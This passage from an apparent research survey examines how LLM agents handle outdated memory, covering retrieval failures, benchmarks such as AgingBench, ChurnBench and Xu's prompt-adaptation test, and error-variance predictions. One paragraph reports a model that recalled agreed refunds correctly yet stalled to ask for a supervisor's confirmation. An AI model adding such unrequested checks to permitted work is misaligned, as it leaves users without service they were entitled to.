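The similarity search retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 of the tasks with changed facts, but the agent failed to act on it in 25 of them, or 45%. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 59%. The 45% figure is more likely too high than too low, because when a person checked 100 of the automatic judgements, all seven disagreements were cases where the program had missed the agent's use of the value. The search often returned the old value too, so some of these failures come from conflicting notes, the problem that Poikarayil and colleagues isolated, rather than from a general neglect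 of memory.

An agent can also remember a fact correctly and still fail to act on it. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the customer-support tasks with changed facts even when it had the full transcripts. It quoted the agreed refunds correctly, then asked for a supervisor's confirmation because the amounts rested only on what the user had said. Mishra and Mishra therefore recommend comparing each model's score with its own score on the full history.

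One study measured the harm from stale notes by subtracting the success rate with corrupted notes from the rate with clean ones. With 30% of the records outdated, success fell by 25 percentage points when a fact store was combined with similarity search. It fell by 20 points with the fact store alone, but that drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The test covered one domain, with ten sequences of five sessions per setting. Results on that scale vary a lot. In three repeats of one setting, similarity search succeeded in 45%, 90% and 75% of cases.

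This measure compares a good memory with a bad one, so it can't show whether a bad memory is worse than none. The success rate can't show this either in tasks that an agent without memory always fails. To show it, the score has to penalise wrong actions. Suppose a correct refund earns 1 point, a refund of the wrong amount loses 3 points, and doing nothing scores 0. An agent whose memory leads to the right refund in 70% of cases and a wrong one in 30% averages −0.2 points, so the company would be better off if the agent had no memory and did nothing.

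### What the benchmarks vary

The theory predicts how the best gain changes with the rate of drift, so a full test should vary that rate and score numerical estimates. AgingBench does vary how often a fact changes. Over 200 sessions, a search of the raw conversation found the current value in 97% of cases when an attribute had 6 versions, 96% with 10, 53% with 20 and 32% with 30. Accuracy on attributes that never changed stayed at 96% or higher.

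But the search returned only ten passages, and accuracy fell sharply once there were more than ten versions. The drop therefore seems to come from the search limit rather than from forgetting at the wrong rate. A test could separate these two causes by keeping the number of versions fixed and spreading them over a longer history.

Two other studies vary how many times a fact changes. In Murshed's data, re-sorting the top two search results by date put the current version first for 96.7% of facts with two versions, but for only 53.3% of facts with three or more. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* breaks down accuracy by how many times a fact has been replaced.

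In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) tested an agent that answers questions from copies of company data. They counted an answer as outdated only if it was wrong now but had been right when the system last refreshed the data, which separates stale information from faulty reasoning. With scheduled refreshes, 180 questions produced 7 outdated answers when the copy was one day old and 4 when it was 28 days old. Without refreshes, the figures were 7 and 45. Contract terms caused none of the 45, because they hardly ever changed. This fits the rule that staleness depends on the checking interval multiplied by the change rate. The researchers recommend varying the two against each other, but leave that test for later.

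All these benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong, as do MEME, FactConsolidation and the tests in *The Memory Trust Gap*. AgingBench would count an estimate of 11.9 minutes as an error if the true value were 12.

Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, does score numerical error. An agent tracks a hidden number between 1 and 100 and keeps its current belief in a persistent prompt. After each guess it learns whether the number is higher or lower and roughly how far away, and in the main test 10% of this feedback is wrong. Over 120 steps, Xu compared seven policies for updating the prompt. These are the errors with Qwen3-14B for two simple baselines and the most accurate policy:

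| When the model rewrites the prompt | Mean absolute error, number jumps | Root-mean-square error, number drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.6 | 19.4 |
| Every 15 steps | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| When enough recent error has built up | 4.4 | 6.8 |

Rewriting on a fixed schedule helped somewhat with jumps but not with drift. Xu varied the amount of wrong feedback but not the speed of the drift, and repeated each test only five times. The number also changed during every run, so the results can't show how much accuracy an agent loses through needless rewriting.

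None of these studies varies the speed of the drift while scoring numerical error, although the predictions for such a test are simple to calculate. With R = 1, the error variances after 100 builds should be:

| Drift variance Q | Best gain | Lowest possible | Fixed gain of 0.27 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.30 | 32.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 3.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

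An agent with a fixed gain of 0.27 would have the lowest possible error variance in the middle row, but roughly twice the lowest possible in the other two. Only an agent that adjusts its gain to the data would stay close to the lowest possible value in all three rows.
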